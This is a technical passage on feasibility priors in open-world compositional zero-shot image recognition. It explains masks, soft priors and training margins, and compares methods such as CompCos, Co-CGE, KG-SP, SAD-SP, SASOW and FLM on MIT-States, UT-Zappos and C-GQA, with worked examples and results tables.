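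MIT-States has a class called "dark fire", which sounds contradictory because fire gives off light. Kim and colleagues found that a language model answers "No" when asked whether dark fire exists, and they explain the class name by the dark surroundings and dim look of the photographs. The way the dataset was built suggests that less thought went into the label. In *Discovering States and Transformations in Image Collections* (2015), Isola, Lim and Adelson describe typing each phrase into an image search engine and having workers remove pictures that didn't show the noun. Workers therefore had to check that a picture showed fire, but didn't have to check whether the fire was dark.

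Broken bridges are possible and not very rare. In the earlier grid of four attributes and four objects, "broken bridge" had test photographs but no training photographs. If someone deleted those test photographs, the pair would become infeasible in the unlabelled sense, although broken bridges would be just as possible as before.

The benchmarks use the unlabelled sense. When Kim and colleagues measure the accuracy of feasibility scores, they count the unseen pairs that have images as feasible and every pair without images as infeasible. *KG-SP* illustrates the difference with a toy example in which "ripe dog" is missing because it is infeasible and "wet apple" is missing because nobody collected a picture. The datasets don't record which reason applies to each missing pair.

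In MIT-States, a rule about word frequencies decided which pairs to collect. Isola and colleagues started with 115 adjectives and 249 nouns. Searching for every combination would have cost too much, and they expected most combinations to be meaningless. They therefore measured how strongly each adjective A and noun N go together in web text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(A, N) = log [ P(A, N) / (P(A) · P(N)) ]

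P(A, N) is the probability of the phrase. The PMI is zero if the phrase is as common as chance would predict, given how common each word is. The shortlist for each noun contained the 20 adjectives with the highest PMI. Adjectives below the shortlist's average PMI were then dropped, which left about nine per noun. An adjective with an antonym was kept only if the antonym also had a high PMI with that noun.

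This rule excludes many ordinary things. It can drop an adjective just for being below average on a list of good matches. It could drop "ripe cherry" because people seldom write "unripe cherry". It also disadvantages very common adjectives, since a phrase has to be more frequent than its words alone would predict. A pair's absence from MIT-States is therefore only weak evidence that the thing doesn't exist.

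### The prior in Bayes' form

Bayes' rule, used in the discussion of shortcuts to explain errors, also determines how much a feasibility prior should count. Given an image, a pair's probability is proportional to the image evidence, p(image | pair), times the prior, p(pair). The ratio of these products for two pairs shows how much more probable one is than the other.

Take a photograph of a pie with a patchy, orange-brown crust. Suppose that its appearance favours "rusty pie" over "baked pie" by 3 to 1, because the colour and texture are closer to rust than to most crusts. Suppose also that photographs of baked pies are 1,000 times as common as photographs of rusty ones. Then

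p(rusty pie | image) / p(baked pie | image) = 3 × 1/1,000 = 0.003

With only these two candidates, "baked pie" has a probability of 99.7%. A clear enough image could still outweigh the prior. A close-up of flaking iron on a pie-shaped garden ornament might favour "rusty" by 5,000 to 1, which would make "rusty pie" the more probable pair by 5 to 1.

Three complications arise in applying this to a real classifier.

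Bayes' rule uses the frequency of each pair among the photographs the program will be given, while a feasibility score rates how plausible the pair is. Contradictory and physically impossible pairs should have a frequency of zero or very close to it, allowing for drawings, sculptures and careless labels. Rare pairs should have a small frequency above zero. Pairs that are merely unlabelled have a frequency of zero on the benchmark but may be quite common elsewhere.

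The strength of the prior also has to suit the scale of the compatibility scores. If a softmax with a temperature of 0.05 turns cosine similarities into probabilities, odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a cosine difference of 0.055, and odds of 1,000 to 1 to a difference of 0.345. If the leading candidates differ by only a few hundredths, as the invented scores in the earlier bias example do, a prior of 1,000 to 1 determines every prediction almost regardless of the image.

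The output of a classifier trained with cross-entropy reflects the frequencies of the training pairs as well as the image, so multiplying it by a prior based on the same frequencies counts them twice. This is a good reason to tune the prior's strength on validation images instead of setting it from real-world frequencies.

### One score, three uses

A feasibility score ρ(c) rates how plausible a pair c is, from −1 (least plausible) to 1 (most plausible). Researchers compute these scores from the seen pairs or from outside knowledge, and can use them as a mask, a soft prior or a margin.

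A mask deletes every pair whose feasibility score ρ(c) is not above a threshold τ, and the program picks the most compatible of the remaining pairs. Mancini and colleagues tune τ on validation images, while *KG-SP* keeps every pair that scores above zero. In Bayes' terms, a mask sets the prior to zero below the threshold and to one constant above it. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so if "rusty pie" is below the threshold, the program can't label even the iron garden ornament a rusty pie. If "rusty pie" just passes, it has the same prior as "baked pie" and wins by 3 to 1.

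**A soft prior adjusts the scores at prediction.** The simplest version multiplies each pair's score by p(pair), as in the pie example. Every pair remains a candidate, and strong evidence can outweigh the prior.

*KG-SP* multiplies image probabilities by feasibility scores only when filling in missing labels during training, in experiments where each photograph is labelled with either its attribute or its object. On the MIT-States validation images, filling in labels from the image alone gave a harmonic mean of 4.5%, and including feasibility scores raised it to 5.3%. For its final predictions, the method uses a mask instead.

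Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Primitives with Feasibility- and Contextuality-Dependence for Open-World Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, use a gentler adjustment at prediction. Their method, SAD-SP, starts with separate probabilities for attribute and object and raises each by a learned weight w between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a further term for context, the score is

p(a) · (1 + w(a)) × p(o) · (1 + w(o))

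Since each bracket lies between 1 and 2, the adjustment can favour one pair over another by a factor of at most 4. "Rusty pie" and "baked pie" have the same object, so only the attribute bracket differs. That limits the factor to 2, which is too small to overturn evidence of 3 to 1. The method needs no threshold and can't delete a right answer, but it can do little to correct a confident mistake. It computes the weights from features of the photograph, so they change from image to image and aren't strictly a prior.

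**A margin acts during training.** CompCos, the method of Mancini and colleagues, compares images with pairs by cosine similarity. In its open-world version, the training loss covers all possible pairs, and each unseen pair has an adjusted score:

adjusted score = cos(image, c) − α · ρ(c)

The minus sign lowers the scores of plausible unseen pairs during training so that the loss pushes them down less. Every training photograph shows a seen pair, so the unseen pairs are always wrong answers, and the loss pushes down hardest on the wrong answers with the highest scores.

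Suppose that "wet tomato" has a feasibility of 0.8 and "ripe dog" has one of −0.2, and that both have a cosine of 0.20 with a training photograph. With α = 0.4, the value for MIT-States, the adjusted scores are −0.12 for "wet tomato" and 0.28 for "ripe dog". At a temperature of 0.05, training therefore pushes against "ripe dog" about 3,000 times as strongly as against "wet tomato". At prediction, the program uses the cosine without the adjustment.

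Most of the improvement in unseen accuracy came from the simpler change of adding all possible pairs to the loss as wrong answers, without feasibility scores. On the validation images of MIT-States, this raised the unseen accuracy of the closed-world version of CompCos from 6.0% to 10.0%. The margins brought it to 10.9%, and phasing them in gradually brought it to 11.0%. The margins accounted for a larger share of the improvement in AUC, which rose from 1.2 to 1.7 with the extra pairs and to 2.1 with the margins. In the closed world, the version with margins did slightly worse, with a test AUC of 4.1 against 4.5 for the version without.

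The differences matter most when a feasibility score is wrong:

| | Mask | Soft prior | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to "rusty pie" | The program can't predict it | It needs stronger evidence to win | Training pushes its embedding away from photographs |
| Can a very clear image still win? | No | Yes, if the evidence outweighs the prior | Yes, but training may have weakened the evidence itself |
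| How to correct a wrong score | Put the pair back on the list | Change one number | Train the model again |

Feasibility priors can't supply visual evidence that the image encoder failed to extract. If the classifier can't tell a wet tomato from a ripe one, feasibility gives little help in choosing, because both pairs are plausible.

### When a prior has to help

If a prior matches how often each pair appears in the test, and the image evidence is accurate, no other rule gets more answers right on average than choosing the pair with the highest product of prior and image evidence. This is a mathematical result, but whether it applies to these benchmarks depends on how closely the test pairs follow the prior, how accurate the scores are, and whether the image evidence is weak enough for a prior to change any answers.

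A mask that kept exactly the labelled pairs would turn the open world into the closed world, so the difference between the two settings is roughly the most that a better mask could gain. For Shift by Analogy on MIT-States, that is 16 points of AUC. But to gain all of it, the mask would have to delete pairs like "wet apple", which have no pictures but are possible, so knowledge about apples could not justify deleting them. Scores based on word associations may also have an unfair advantage on MIT-States, because its pairs were chosen using word associations.

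The feasible pairs can differ greatly from the pairs that appear in a dataset. In UT-Zappos, 76 of the 192 pairs have no images, although Mancini and colleagues judge the vast majority of the 192 feasible. An expert on shoes would accept nearly all of those 76, and each acceptance would count as an error on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues compared scores from ConceptNet, a database of associations between words, with scores from a language model that had seen examples of the training pairs. They rejected 10 of the 76 pairs using ConceptNet and 35 using the language model. Most of those 35 are probably real kinds of shoe. Yet with the same image-text model, the language model's scores gave a better AUC, 30.0 against 26.9. At least part of that gain probably comes from predicting which pairs the dataset contains.

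Mancini and colleagues tested the feasibility scores on MIT-States by ranking the unseen pairs by score and keeping only the top half, then only the bottom half. With the closed-world version of CompCos, unseen accuracy was 6.9% with the top half and 0.1% with the bottom half, compared with 6.0% with all pairs kept. Accuracy would have been the same for both halves if the scores were meaningless, so they do contain information about which pairs have images.

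Removing half the list still leaves more than 13,000 candidates, and stricter cuts are less reliable. Kim and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on unseen pairs in validation images. On MIT-States, the threshold chosen this way for word-vector scores ruled out 93% of the pairs without images, but also 48% of the unseen pairs with images.

**Is the image evidence weak?** If the image always settled the matter, a prior would change nothing. These results are for the validation images of MIT-States in the open world. The first five rows use the mask of Mancini and colleagues, and the last uses the ConceptNet mask of *KG-SP*:

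| Method | U without mask | U with mask | AUC without mask | AUC with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular networks | 1.3% | 4.1% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| LabelEmbed+ | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CompCos, closed-world version | 6.0% | 8.1% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| SymNet | 7.9% | 7.9% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CompCos with margins | 11.0% | 11.2% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| *KG-SP*, separate classifiers | 7.4% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

As expected, the two weakest methods gain the most in proportion, but weakness can't be the whole explanation, because SymNet and the closed-world version of CompCos start with the same AUC and the mask helps only CompCos. Mancini and colleagues point out that SymNet judges attribute and object separately at prediction, which already makes it robust to distractors. *KG-SP*, which also uses separate classifiers, gains little too. CompCos, by contrast, gives every pair its own embedding, and without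 margins nothing in its training keeps the embedding of "rusty pie" away from those of pie photographs.

The number of distractors is a poor guide to how much a mask will help. On C-GQA, about 97% of the candidate pairs have no images, but masking raised the validation AUC of the classifiers in *KG-SP* only from 3.9 to 4.0.

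## Estimating feasibility from the seen pairs

A feasibility prior needs a score for every pair, including pairs that nobody has photographed. CompCos, the open-world method of Mancini and colleagues, computes these scores from the seen pairs alone. Scores could also come from outside sources such as word databases and language models, but in 2021 these had obvious flaws. Mancini and colleagues note that "dry dog" was missing from the word database ConceptNet, and that a language model might accept "cored dog" because people write about cored hot dogs. A seen pair, by contrast, comes with a photograph, so it is possible unless the label is wrong.

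The method assumes that similar objects share attributes and dissimilar objects don't. Suppose the training set has small cats and wet dogs. Since cats and dogs are similar, wet cats and small dogs are probably possible too.

### Two similarity scores

In CompCos every attribute and every object has a vector, written φ. It starts as a word embedding, which reflects the contexts where the word occurs in text, and changes during training. For an attribute a and an object o, the object-side score compares o with the objects seen with a and keeps the best match:

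ρobj(a, o) = max cos(φ(o), φ(o′)), over all objects o′ seen with a

The attribute-side score does the same for the attributes seen with o:

ρatt(a, o) = max cos(φ(a), φ(a′)), over all attributes a′ seen with o

The feasibility score ρ is the average of the two. Seen pairs simply get a score of 1.

Suppose the seen pairs are small cat, wet dog and ripe tomato. With invented similarities, two unseen pairs score as follows:

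| Unseen pair | Object side | Attribute side | Feasibility ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet cat | cat and dog, 0.8 | wet and small, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ripe dog | dog and tomato, 0.1 | ripe and wet, 0.3 | 0.2 |

A mask with a threshold of 0.35 keeps "wet cat" and deletes "ripe dog". "Ripe dog" scores higher on the attribute side, but "wet cat" scores so much higher on the object side that it ranks first overall.

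On the validation images of MIT-States, using either score alone gave an AUC of 1.9. Taking the larger of the two scores gave 2.0, and averaging them gave 2.1. Mancini and colleagues suggest that averaging works best because it produces fewer extreme scores.

Because each side keeps only the best match, one wrong label can greatly raise a pair's feasibility score. If someone had labelled a training photograph "ripe cat", the object side of "ripe dog" would rise from 0.1 to 0.8, and the pair's feasibility to 0.55, well above the threshold of 0.35. This is a concern on MIT-States, where many labels are wrong.

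A simpler score would compare the attribute's vector directly with the object's. *Learning Graph Embeddings for Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* tried this in Co-CGE, a graph-based successor to CompCos, and got a validation AUC of 1.7, against 2.5 with the two-sided score. The paper attributes the gap to direct comparison favouring attributes tied to a few objects, as "inflated" is to "balloon". "Wet" applies to so many objects that its vector isn't especially close to any of them.

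### Why the margin subtracts more from feasible pairs

CompCos can use the scores as a mask at prediction, a margin in training, or both. The margin's formula, cos(image, c) − α · ρ(c), puzzles many readers because it seems to penalise feasible pairs. With α = 0.4, for example, it subtracts 0.20 from the score for "wet cat" but only 0.08 from the score for "ripe dog".

But the subtraction applies only in training, where both pairs are always wrong answers, so a lower score means a weaker push away from the photograph. The push is proportional to a pair's softmax probability. If the two pairs have equal cosines with a photograph and the temperature is 0.05, then

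push on "ripe dog" / push on "wet cat" = exp(0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.05) = exp(2.4) ≈ 11

The infeasible pair, "ripe dog", gets a push about 11 times as strong as the one "wet cat" gets. The two pushes would be equal only if the cosine of "ripe dog" were 0.12 lower than that of "wet cat". The program uses the plain cosine at prediction, so a learned gap like this makes it less likely to choose the infeasible pair.

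Training can't set each pair's cosine independently, because CompCos computes a pair's embedding by joining the attribute's vector to the object's and applying one learned matrix, W. Pushing "ripe dog" away therefore also changes vectors that "ripe tomato" and "wet dog" depend on.

The strength of the margin varies widely between datasets. With the C-GQA settings (α = 0.1, temperature 0.02), the same 0.3 difference in feasibility would make one push 4.5 times as strong as the other. With the UT-Zappos settings (α = 1, temperature 0.02), the ratio would be about 3.3 million, although most pairs in that dataset are feasible.

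The scores also change during training because they depend on vectors that the model is still learning. Mancini and colleagues therefore use a warm-up, raising α steadily from zero to its full value over the first 15 passes through the training data.

### How much the feasibility scores contribute

Mancini and colleagues added the parts of the training method one at a time and tested each version on the validation images of MIT-States, without a mask:

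| Training | S | U | HM | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world version, only seen pairs in the loss | 28.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| All pairs in the loss, no margins | 25.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| With margins | 27.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| With margins and warm-up | 27.1 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 2.1 |

The AUC rises by 0.9 in total, and 0.5 of that comes from the first step, which puts all pairs in the loss without using any feasibility score.

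That first step lowers the best seen accuracy by 2.6 points, which Mancini and colleagues attribute to treating all unseen pairs alike. The margins recover 1.6 of those points and slightly raise unseen accuracy, so the scores do help. The warm-up adds a further 0.1 of AUC, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

### Co-CGE: feasibility inside a graph

Co-CGE combines CompCos with the graph of CGE, in which every attribute, object and pair is a node that averages its neighbours' vectors. In the open world, the plain graph would let "ripe dog" influence the vector for "dog" as much as "wet dog" does. Co-CGE weights the connections by feasibility to prevent this:

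- **Between an attribute and an object,** the weight is the feasibility of the pair they form.
- **From a pair to its attribute and its object,** the weight is the feasibility of that pair.
- **From an attribute or an object to a pair that contains it,** the weight stays at 1.

Negative scores count as zero, which removes the connection. A graph might contain the object "dog", the attributes "wet" and "ripe", and the pairs "wet dog" and "ripe dog". Without weights, "dog" averages five vectors, and "ripe" and "ripe dog" supply 40% of the result. If "ripe dog" has a feasibility of 0.2, those two nodes have a combined weight of 0.4 out of 3.4, and their share falls to 12%.

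The third kind of connection keeps its full weight because a pair has only one attribute and one object to learn from. Weakening those connections would leave most unseen pairs with poorer vectors than seen pairs. On the MIT-States validation images, keeping the weight at 1 raised the AUC by 0.6 on average.

Co-CGE also computes feasibility scores from the graph's output vectors and, like CompCos, uses them as margins in the loss. With these margins and a frozen image encoder, the graph had a validation AUC of 2.4 with all weights set to 1, and 2.5 with the feasibility weights. CompCos had an AUC of 2.1, so most of the improvement came from the graph itself. Retraining the image encoder raised the AUC to 2.8.

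These are the open-world results on the test images:

| AUC | MIT-States | C-GQA | UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCos, closed-world version | 0.9 | 0.20 | 20.8 |
| CompCos | 1.6 | 0.39 | 21.3 |
| Co-CGE, frozen encoder | 2.0 | 0.37 | 21.3 |
| Co-CGE, closed-world version, retrained encoder | 1.1 | 0.53 | 23.1 |
| Co-CGE, retrained encoder | 2.3 | 0.78 | 23.3 |

With a retrained encoder, Co-CGE has twice the AUC of CompCos on C-GQA, but with a frozen one it does slightly worse. Comparing the last two rows is a fairer test of the open-world training, because both versions retrain the encoder. That training doubles the AUC on MIT-States and raises it by about half on C-GQA, but makes almost no difference on UT-Zappos. KG-SP, which has separate classifiers and takes its feasibility scores from outside knowledge, also reached 0.78 on C-GQA, so that score doesn't require a graph of pairs.

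### What a mask adds to each model

A mask can use the scores from CompCos or Co-CGE with any model, without retraining it. The Co-CGE experiments compared both masks on the MIT-States validation images. The row for CompCos with margins comes from Mancini and colleagues, who tested only their own mask:

| AUC | No mask | CompCos mask | Co-CGE mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular networks (TMN) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
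| LabelEmbed+ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| SymNet | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| CompCos, closed-world version | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| CompCos with margins | 2.1 | 2.2 | – |
| Co-CGE, closed-world version | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Co-CGE | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

A mask mainly helps models that score whole pairs and train only on seen ones, such as the modular networks. SymNet, which scores attribute and object separately, does not improve with the CompCos mask. The Co-CGE mask does better than the CompCos mask on every model tested with both, including SymNet.

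When Mancini and colleagues deleted the less feasible half of the unseen pairs, the unseen accuracy of CompCos with margins rose only from 11.0% to 11.1%. Its training had already used the same feasibility scores, so the model was evidently assigning very few photographs to those pairs.

The closed-world version of Co-CGE gains the most. The Co-CGE mask raises its AUC from 1.6 to 2.6, close to the 2.8 of the full method. A good mask can therefore provide most of the AUC gain from open-world training, although here obtaining the scores required training the full Co-CGE model first.

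The threshold also matters. *KG-SP* applied the CompCos scores as a mask on its own classifiers. A threshold of zero, the midpoint of the cosine scale, left the AUC unchanged at 1.3, while a threshold tuned on validation images raised it to 1.4. Tuning requires labelled photographs of some unseen pairs, which a user with a truly open list might not have.

### Where the premise fails

Tomatoes and dogs can both be wet, although they have little else in common. With the three seen pairs in the earlier example, "wet tomato" has an object side of 0.1 (tomato and dog) and an attribute side of 0.3 (wet and ripe). Its feasibility is 0.2, the same as that of "ripe dog", so no threshold could keep one and delete the other. The two scores would be equal with any vectors, because both pairs depend on the same two similarities, dog with tomato and wet with ripe.

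More training pairs can solve this. If the training set also had a wet apple, and apples and tomatoes had a similarity of 0.7, the feasibility of "wet tomato" would rise to 0.5, while "ripe dog" would stay at 0.2. The method can therefore handle an attribute that applies to very different objects, as long as the training set pairs that attribute with an object similar to the one being scored. On MIT-States this is far from certain, since an attribute appears in training with about 11 of the 245 objects on average, and an object with about 5 of the 115 attributes.

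Mancini and colleagues point out that a mask may delete valid pairs, because "wet" can apply to tomatoes even if tomatoes and dogs are far apart in the vector space. This is their main reason for using margins.

The premise can also fail the other way, when similar objects have different attributes. CompCos ranks potato among the three most feasible objects for "unripe", and milk among the three most feasible for "molten". Potatoes don't ripen as fruit does, and milk is already liquid. The scores probably come from other foods that appear with these attributes in training, though Mancini and colleagues don't trace them to particular training pairs.

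Other errors come from words with several meanings. On MIT-States, where "standing" describes buildings, as in "standing tower", CompCos ranks it among the three least feasible attributes for a dog. C-GQA has standing cats, and there Co-CGE ranks "standing" sixth among the attributes for a dog. *Learning Graph Embeddings for Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* acknowledges that the scores depend heavily on the dataset and can't capture meanings missing from it. Kim and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their method, which also relies on seen pairs. If the training set described animals only by texture, as in "furry", the method might reject pairs that describe an animal's age.

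*Structure-aware Prompt Adaptation from Seen to Unseen for Open-Vocabulary Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) notes that embeddings learned only from text sometimes place antonyms close together, because the words occur in similar contexts. This makes it harder to tell a sharp knife from a blunt one in a photograph, but it mostly helps when estimating feasibility, since most things that can be sharp can also be blunt.

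The published rankings suggest that the scores mainly reflect broad categories. They correctly put "diced camera", "sunny laptop" and "runny cat" near the bottom, since these pairs apply terms for cooking, weather and liquids to the wrong kind of object. The mistakes on "unripe potato" and "molten milk" are within a single category, food. Relying on broad categories would also help explain the small gains on UT-Zappos, where every object is a kind of shoe.

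MIT-States may make the premise look more reliable than it is, because its pairs were chosen using word associations. Word embeddings place nouns close together when they occur in similar contexts, so nouns with similar vectors were likely to be paired with similar adjectives when the dataset was built.

Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit carries over to a different dataset. When trained on MIT-States and tested on C-GQA, Co-CGE recognised 3.0% of photographs of unseen pairs, compared with 1.7% for its closed-world version. When trained on C-GQA and tested on MIT-States, both versions recognised 0.3%.

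### The same formula with fixed word vectors

The two-sided score is still used, mostly to mask infeasible pairs in models based on CLIP. Nayak and colleagues computed it from GloVe vectors, which are word embeddings learned from text, and tuned the threshold on validation images. *GIPCOL* (2023) did the same. *FlowComposer* (2026) and *DIFFCZSL* (2026) also filter out infeasible pairs after training, following earlier work.

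Unlike learned vectors, GloVe vectors do not adapt to the training images and labels, which can change whether even ordinary pairs count as feasible. CompCos, with its learned vectors, ranks "small dog" among the most feasible unseen pairs in MIT-States, but Kim and colleagues found that the GloVe version rejects it.

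## Estimating feasibility from outside knowledge

The seen pairs alone can't show that "wet tomato" is more feasible than "ripe dog" unless the training set has a similar pair, such as "wet apple". A source outside the dataset might, because people write about wet tomatoes even if no benchmark includes a photo of one. The two-sided score from CompCos already draws on some of that writing through GloVe vectors, but only to compare new pairs with seen ones. A word database or a language model can rate the new pair directly.

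### KG-SP: a mask from ConceptNet

*KG-SP*, by Karthik, Mancini and Akata, multiplies the probabilities from two separate classifiers and deletes implausible pairs with the help of ConceptNet, a graph that joins words and phrases by labelled links. The simplest approach would be to look up each pair in the graph, but ConceptNet has entries for very few of them. The method therefore uses word vectors called Numberbatch, which combine the links in the graph with older word embeddings such as GloVe. The feasibility score is the cosine similarity of the two words:

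ρ(a, o) = cos(n(a), n(o))

Here n is a word's Numberbatch vector. Among pairs with a feasibility score above zero, the program predicts the one with the highest p(a | x) · p(o | x). Suppose that for a photograph of a cracked, hazy screen, the classifiers give "laptop" 0.9, "cloudy" 0.40 and "shattered" 0.35. The product is 0.36 for "cloudy laptop" and 0.32 for "shattered laptop". ConceptNet ranks "cloudy" among the three least feasible attributes for a laptop and "shattered" among the three most feasible. If "cloudy laptop" has a feasibility score below zero, the program predicts "shattered laptop" instead.

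Relatedness differs from feasibility, however. On MIT-States the five highest-scoring pairs are "painted paint", "muddy mud", "frozen ice", "mossy moss" and "cloudy cloud". The five lowest include "grimy balloon" and "thin garage", which are possible but rarely come up in writing. "Molten flame" scores well because the two words appear in similar contexts. "Raw" is the top attribute for a camera, presumably because photographers write about raw image files.

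These scores are higher for attributes associated with only a few objects, as in the direct comparison that Co-CGE's developers tried. For example, the top attributes for a balloon are "inflated", "deflated" and "filled".

Karthik and colleagues also tried other sources on MIT-States and C-GQA. When the filter compared FastText vectors directly, it accepted nearly every pair, and word2vec and GloVe vectors made it only somewhat stricter. The researchers also prompted GPT-2, an early language model, with a yes-or-no question about each pair and kept the pair if "Yes" was the more likely next word. This rejected more of the pairs without images, but also many that the datasets contain. ConceptNet offered the best compromise between rejecting pairs without images and keeping those in the datasets.

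ConceptNet's clearest advantage is that it needs no seen pairs. It could therefore still be used in the experiments where each training photograph had only an attribute or an object label, which ruled out the CompCos scores. Leaving the missing labels blank gave a harmonic mean of 4.8%. Letting the classifiers fill them in without ConceptNet did slightly worse, because the classifiers could produce impossible pairs and then learn from them. Filling them in with ConceptNet's help improved on leaving them blank by only half a percentage point.

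### How much of the gain comes from knowledge?

With full labels, outside knowledge contributes little to KG-SP's results, which come mostly from classifying attributes and objects separately. Karthik and colleagues showed this with CGE, the graph method that scores whole pairs. They summed its pair scores to get one score per attribute and one per object, then predicted the two separately. With a frozen image encoder and no outside knowledge, accuracy on unseen pairs in the validation images rose from 5.7% to 7.8% on MIT-States and from 30.0% to 46.6% on UT-Zappos.

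Later work built on the same classifiers. The table below gives open-world AUC on the test images, with a retrained image encoder. VisProd++ is an earlier method that uses two separate classifiers and no ConceptNet mask. SAD-SP and SASOW are successors to KG-SP.

| AUC | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGE, whole pairs | 1.0 | 23.1 | 0.47 |
| VisProd++ | 1.2 | 26.5 | 0.75 |
| KG-SP | 1.3 | 26.5 | 0.78 |
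| SAD-SP | 1.4 | 28.4 | 1.00 |
| KG-SP, rerun for comparison with SASOW | 1.3 | 25.7 | 0.69 |
| SASOW | 1.6 | 25.2 | 0.85 |

KG-SP is barely ahead of VisProd++ on any dataset.

### SAD-SP: feasibility and context together

SAD-SP, a 2022 method by Liu and colleagues, learns feasibility from the seen pairs instead of outside knowledge. One small network uses the object features of a photograph to give every attribute a weight w between 0 and 1. Another uses the attribute features to weight the objects. If the training set has wet tigers and small cats, the first network learns to favour "wet" for tigers and "small" for cats. Since tigers and cats have similar features, it also gives a high weight to "small" for tigers and "wet" for cats. CompCos also assumes that similar objects share attributes, but it uses word similarity rather than visual similarity.

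To handle contextual dependence, another network rewrites the attribute features to remove information about the object. During training, a classifier tries to recover the object from the rewritten features, and the network learns to leave it with nothing better than an even guess across all objects. A further classifier tries to tell rewritten features from real ones, which discourages the network from producing noise. The same happens on the object side. The rewritten features yield a second attribute probability, pc(a), and the final attribute score is

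0.70 · p(a) + 0.25 · w(a) · p(a) + 0.05 · pc(a)

The program multiplies this by the matching score for the object. With these weights, feasibility can favour one attribute over another by a factor of at most 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, compared with 2 in the simpler version given earlier. That is barely enough to reverse a lead of 0.40 to 0.30, since 0.95 × 0.30 is 0.285 and 0.70 × 0.40 is 0.280.

The feasibility adjustment makes little difference at prediction. With both the feasibility and context terms switched off at that stage, SAD-SP's AUC was 1.270 on MIT-States, 28.4 on UT-Zappos and 0.964 on C-GQA. Adding feasibility alone gave 1.274, 28.2 and 0.975, and adding both terms gave 1.362, 28.4 and 1.002. On UT-Zappos and C-GQA, SAD-SP therefore had most of its lead over VisProd++ without either term. That lead seems to come from the extra training losses, which Liu and colleagues credit with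 improving the encoder and the classifiers.

The learned weights identify some real pairs. In C-GQA, the three pairs the network rates highest for a tail are "long tail", "blue tail" and "hairy tail". Only "long tail" appears in training, but "blue tail" has test images. A low weight, however, may mean only that training examples were scarce. "Feathered" appears in training only with "wing", so the network has little basis for extending it to other objects, whether hats or cauliflowers.

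### SASOW: better classifiers, same mask

Chang and Tsai (2025), in *Self-Attention with State-Object Weighted Combination for Compositional Zero Shot Learning*, keep KG-SP's ConceptNet mask and change the classifiers. Their method, SASOW, adds self-attention to each one, a step that reweights the image features according to how they relate to one another. It also reduces the influence of the weaker classifier, usually the one for attributes, by raising its probabilities to a power:

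score = p(a | x)^(attribute accuracy / object accuracy) · p(o | x)

If the classifiers are right 51% and 72% of the time, the power is 0.71. Applying this power can't change which attribute ranks first, so it matters only when the mask or the calibration bias rules out pairing the top attribute with the top object.

A classifier might give a shoe probabilities of 0.60 for leather and 0.20 for suede, and 0.50 for boots and 0.20 for sandals. If "leather boots" is ruled out, the plain product ranks "leather sandals" (0.12) above "suede boots" (0.10). The power reduces the ratio of leather to suede from 3 to about 2.2, which is less than the ratio of boots to sandals, so "suede boots" ranks higher. On UT-Zappos, adding the weighting to the self-attention classifiers lowered attribute accuracy from 51.2% to 49.1% and raised object accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. Best unseen accuracy rose from 50.8%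 to 53.1%, but AUC fell from 25.4 to 25.2.

Self-attention alone accounts for nearly all of SASOW's gains on the two large datasets, reaching an AUC of 1.6 on MIT-States and 0.84 on C-GQA. Chang and Tsai suspected that self-attention helps to locate objects in cluttered scenes, which UT-Zappos lacks because it shows each shoe in the centre of a white background. When they moved the shoes around and coloured the backgrounds, self-attention raised the AUC on UT-Zappos too, from 20.1 to 21.8.

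The abstract reports a gain of 1.7 points in unseen accuracy over KG-SP on UT-Zappos, but the results table shows a gain of 1.0 over the published figure, or 1.6 over the rerun. The rerun is the safer baseline because the paper lists 6,963 training pairs for C-GQA, which is the count for the old version of the dataset.

### FLM: asking a language model

Kim and colleagues returned to the yes-or-no question with larger language models. In the basic form of their method, Feasibility with Language Models (FLM), they ask the model whether, say, a dark fire exists in the real world and instruct it to answer with a single word.

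A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, which a softmax would turn into a probability. FLM uses the logit of "Yes" as a pair's feasibility score and deletes every pair that scores below a threshold τ. Logits rank the pairs instead of only sorting them into two groups, as yes-or-no answers would, so a pair that narrowly gets a "No" can still pass if τ is low enough. With Vicuna-13B, the open model in the main experiments, logits worked better than yes-or-no answers.

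The score leaves out the logit of "No", which may add some noise. Suppose "Yes" and "No" have logits of 12 and 14 for one pair, and 10 and 6 for another. Between these two answers, "Yes" has a probability of 12% for the first pair and 98% for the second, yet FLM ranks the first pair higher.

Given only the basic question, the model rejects pairs like "dark fire", which is a class in MIT-States. FLM therefore puts a list of seen pairs before the question, each sharing the attribute or the object with the new pair, and changes the question to whether the new pair fits the list. The model accepts "dark fire" when the list includes "dark lightning". Similarly, "ruffled bed" helps it accept "ruffled chair", and "tan armchair" helps it accept "teal armchair".

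The list changes the question from whether a dark fire exists to whether it fits beside "dark lightning", which depends partly on how the dataset's builders used the word "dark". That suits a benchmark, which counts a pair as feasible if it has images.

Kim and colleagues tested the importance of the examples by using each version as a mask for CSP, a method that adapts CLIP by learning new vectors for the attribute and object words in its prompts:

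| AUC with CSP | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question, no examples | 4.70 | 23.1 | 0.52 |
| 5 related examples | 4.74 | 24.0 | 0.76 |
| 20 related examples | 5.12 | 30.0 | 0.63 |
| Up to 200 random examples | 4.50 | 24.8 | 0.72 |
| Related examples as questions, each answered "Yes" | 3.39 | 26.7 | 0.49 |
| Full FLM | 5.76 | 30.0 | 1.13 |
| GloVe mask | 5.12 | 22.6 | 1.09 |

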